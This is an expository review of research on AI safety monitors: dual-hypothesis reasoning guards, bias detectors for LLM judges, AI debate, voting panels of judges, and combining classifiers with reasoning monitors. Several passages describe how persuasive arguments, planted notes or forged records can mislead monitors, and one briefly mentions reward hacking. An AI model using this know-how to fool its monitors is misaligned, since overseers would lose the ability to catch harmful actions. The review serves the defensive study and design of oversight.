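Developers often train reasoning guards on traces written to justify a known label. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, argue that this discourages a guard from considering the other interpretation. Their guard, ARBITER, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, writes the strongest case that a prompt is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, then a short comparison. It then names the stronger case and outputs a label and, for unsafe prompts, the phrases responsible. The design is based on the assumption that reasoning protects a guard, but only if the guard has to consider both sides.

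ARBITER also uses an unusual training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. An ordinary loss averages over every token, so a one-word label counts for little beside the reasoning. Islam and colleagues average within each part of the output first and then add the parts:

*L* = Σ*_c* *λ_c L_c*

Here *L_c* is the average error in part *c*, such as the reasoning or the label, and *λ_c* is its weight. Another term rewards comparisons that favor the correct case. The table shows mean F1 for guards trained on each of three moderation datasets and tested on all three.

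| Guard | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary loss | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| Single line of reasoning, ordinary loss | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Both sides, ordinary loss | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Single line of reasoning, new loss | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Both sides, new loss (ARBITER) | 86.0 | 76.8 |

Arguing both sides improved results by 1.7 points on unfamiliar data but lowered them by 0.4 points on familiar data. Changing the training loss had a much larger effect. With the ordinary loss, both kinds of reasoning did worse on average than no reasoning. The comparison doesn't include a guard trained with the new loss but without reasoning, so ARBITER's small lead over the non-reasoning guard may come from the loss alone.

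ARBITER takes 0.664 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a guard without reasoning. The comparison it writes also doesn't always determine the verdict. Two people read 200 traces and found that the comparison conflicted with the final label in about 15% of them.

Islam and colleagues didn't test ARBITER on prompts with added justifications, so its resistance to persuasion is unknown. It caught 96% of harmful prompts in a collection of disguised requests and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones, but they didn't compare it with single-line reasoning on that test. Having the guard make the strongest case for "safe" could also backfire, because it would have to put the interested party's excuse in its best form. The guard would then need to rebut that excuse when making the case for "unsafe".

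### Bias checkers and second looks

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, use a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to check an LLM judge's verdicts. The detector reads the case and the verdict, writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and gives a new verdict. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit. The method assumes that deliberation protects a judge if a specially trained model does it.

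The 8-billion-parameter version of the detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 18.5 percentage points across three very different gains: 37.2 points for a bias towards long answers, 9.9 for a claim that most people prefer the wrong answer, and 8.5 for emotional tone. The length test was extreme, pairing a correct answer of about two tokens, just the final number, with a wrong solution of about 139 tokens. On two outside benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version added only one to two points, although the 14-billion-parameter version added 5 to 11.

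Most of the detector's effect on GPT-4o came from its written analysis. Under the false majority claim, the judge's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.6% when it saw only whether the detector had found bias, and to 59.0% when it saw the full analysis. The detector therefore works mostly by persuading the judge, and an attacker may also be able to persuade a judge that responds to such arguments. The detector reads the attacker's text too, so a persuasive enough argument could mislead both.

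Yang and colleagues also trained a detector that gave only a label. It did well on the original test but got most items wrong when the researchers changed the data so that the longer answer, or the one the majority preferred, was always right. It had apparently learned to favour short answers and minority opinions. The detector trained to reason kept its accuracy. This is some evidence that learning to reason can stop a monitor from relying on a superficial cue, though the two detectors also differed in how they produced labels.

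Running the 8B detector takes about 1.5 seconds and costs about a quarter of a cent per item, not counting the judge's second ruling. Telling the judge to avoid bias costs almost nothing, but it raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy under the false majority claim only from 65.6% to 66.4%, compared with 71.0% with the detector. The stricter grading prompt that protected GPT-4o-mini in Zhou and colleagues' tests worked much better, perhaps because it defined what to look for.

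Asking a judge to reconsider its own verdict is another easy remedy. It should help most when the judge can redo a calculation, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did when a user disputed its arithmetic. A judge has less to recheck on matters of preference. THEATER found that accuracy on these dropped after a prompt to self-reflect, but almost all of the drop came from one model. The evidence is too limited to show that self-reflection generally helps with facts and harms subjective judgments.

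### Opposing advocates

In the version of AI debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a weaker model or a person decides between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Debate therefore assumes, as supporters of adversary hearings do, that a judge can use arguments well when a capable opponent challenges them.

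Khan and colleagues gave this idea influential support in 2024, using debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In later experiments without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that debate can look better than it is when researchers compare it with a single adviser forced to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse.

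In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, with three turns each of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy among judges who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

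These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The judges who read debates started below chance, so they had more room to improve. Final judgments were correct in 53 of 92 cases after debate and 39 of 80 after hearing one adviser, a gap that chance could explain.

Debate had mixed effects on language models that judged without an assigned belief. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%.

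How much debate is worth running may also depend on how weak the judge is. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge did better when it read an opponent's reply, and better still when the first debater could answer that reply. The standard judge did not benefit from the extra answer.

Each verdict in the debate format used by Carro and colleagues requires six contributions from a strong model before the judge starts, which is too slow for most requests. A safety monitor also usually sees the same text as an advocate would, and debate has helped least then. Debate is more promising for the few cases where an advocate can look up something the monitor can't.

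### Panels of monitors

Several monitors voting independently can reveal which cases are doubtful. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven LLM judges from seven providers decided whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct. When the judges split 4 to 3, the majority was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% for all other votes. These narrow splits accounted for 16% of the items and about a third of the errors. An operator could send them to a person, but this would require seven model calls per item plus the review.

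Letting the judges confer removes this warning. Shu showed each judge the other six verdicts with short excerpts of their reasoning, then asked it to decide again. Comparisons across rounds cover only the 291 items on which every judge gave a readable answer in every round, and these were easier than average. After one round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, and in a slightly larger set, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had seen. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. After three rounds, the panel still got 22 items wrong, all by unanimous vote.

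Disagreement among the judges was originally little better than random selection at flagging the panel's errors on these items. It flagged 16 of the 24 errors, a figure Shu emphasises, but the judges had disagreed on about 60% of the items. The narrow splits in the full set are a more useful warning of error.

A control test makes it harder to attribute the 96.3% figure to conformity. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity still rose by about 80% as much as with the full procedure, and a similar number of verdicts changed. Most of those changes must therefore also have gone the majority's way, although the judges couldn't see the majority verdict. Showing the real verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of the full rise. Adding the reasons raised unanimity by only another 4.3 percentage points.

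Carro and colleagues also found that voting worked better than discussion. Human judges reached 65.3% accuracy when their votes were weighted by confidence, and discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these panels, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

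Even without discussion, extra judges add less than their number suggests. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation *φ*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured *φ* = 0.391 for nine LLM judges, which makes them worth only 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced less than one. An argument that persuades every member of a panel also produces no disagreement to warn anyone.

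Zanolini therefore counts sources of evidence instead of votes, approving a payment only if the monitors in favour have read at least two different records. In a new set of tests, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule based on votes, and both let through about 0.1% of frauds. One planted note still defeated it by leaving only two approving monitors, both of which had read the invoice. Adding a simple program, which can't be persuaded, to compare the payment with the company's records solved this. These rules need independent records, which chatbot requests usually lack.

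### Pairing a single-pass classifier with a reasoning monitor

If reasoning makes a monitor vulnerable to some arguments and protects it from others, a single-pass classifier and a reasoning monitor should make different mistakes. Combining them could be safer than using either one alone. The gain depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on how often both are wrong about the same input.

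*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) draws a general rule from a small test with two simple monitors. The rule is that blocking when either monitor objects helps if the two miss different harmful items, and blocking only when both object helps if they raise different false alarms.

Suppose each monitor misses a share *m₁* or *m₂* of harmful items when an argument is present, and their misses have correlation *φ*. Both miss the same item with probability

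*m₁m₂* + *φ*√(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*)*m₂*(1 − *m₂*)).

The table uses two invented monitors that each miss 10% of harmful items and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones. For correlated errors, it uses the value of 0.391 measured among LLM judges.

| Invented example | One monitor | Block if either objects | Block only if both object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items missed, independent errors | 10% | 1.0% | 19.0% |
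| Harmful items missed, correlated errors | 10% | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| Harmless items blocked, independent errors | 5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Harmless items blocked, correlated errors | 5% | 7.9% | 2.1% |

A second monitor helps much less if it tends to make the same errors as the first, though it also adds fewer false alarms. Classifiers and reasoning monitors probably share many errors, since prompts that sway typed models also tend to sway LLM judges.

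In the usual two-stage arrangement, the reasoning monitor reviews only what the classifier flags and can overrule it. The system blocks an item only if both monitors flag it, so someone with a good argument has to persuade only one of them. Setting the classifier to flag many more items reduces this risk at the first stage, but not at the second.

Running both a reasoning monitor and a small encoder on everything, and blocking whatever either one flags, would be safer. Given Na's cost estimate, an operator who already has a reasoning monitor could add the encoder almost for free, but adding a reasoning monitor to an encoder would be expensive.

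The closest measurement of such a pair comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which combined a linear probe on the chatbot's internal activations with a separate classifier that reads the conversation. The pair resisted attacks better than either part alone because the two picked up partly different signals. In the full system, a probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the pair. This system refused only 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that reliably got detailed answers to all the target questions. Neither part of the pair writes out reasoning, however, so the result shows that combining different signals helps but doesn't show whether reasoning does.

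Giving two monitors different inputs may matter more than making only one of them reason. Among Zanolini's twelve monitors, sharing a record strongly predicted which pairs would fail together (a rank correlation of 0.70), while sharing a base model didn't (0.01). This partly reflects the experiment's design, because a forged record could reach only the monitors that read it. An operator can apply the finding by giving the classifier only the proposed action, and giving the reasoning monitor both the action and the agent's explanation. The classifier can then still flag the action if the explanation persuades the reasoning monitor.
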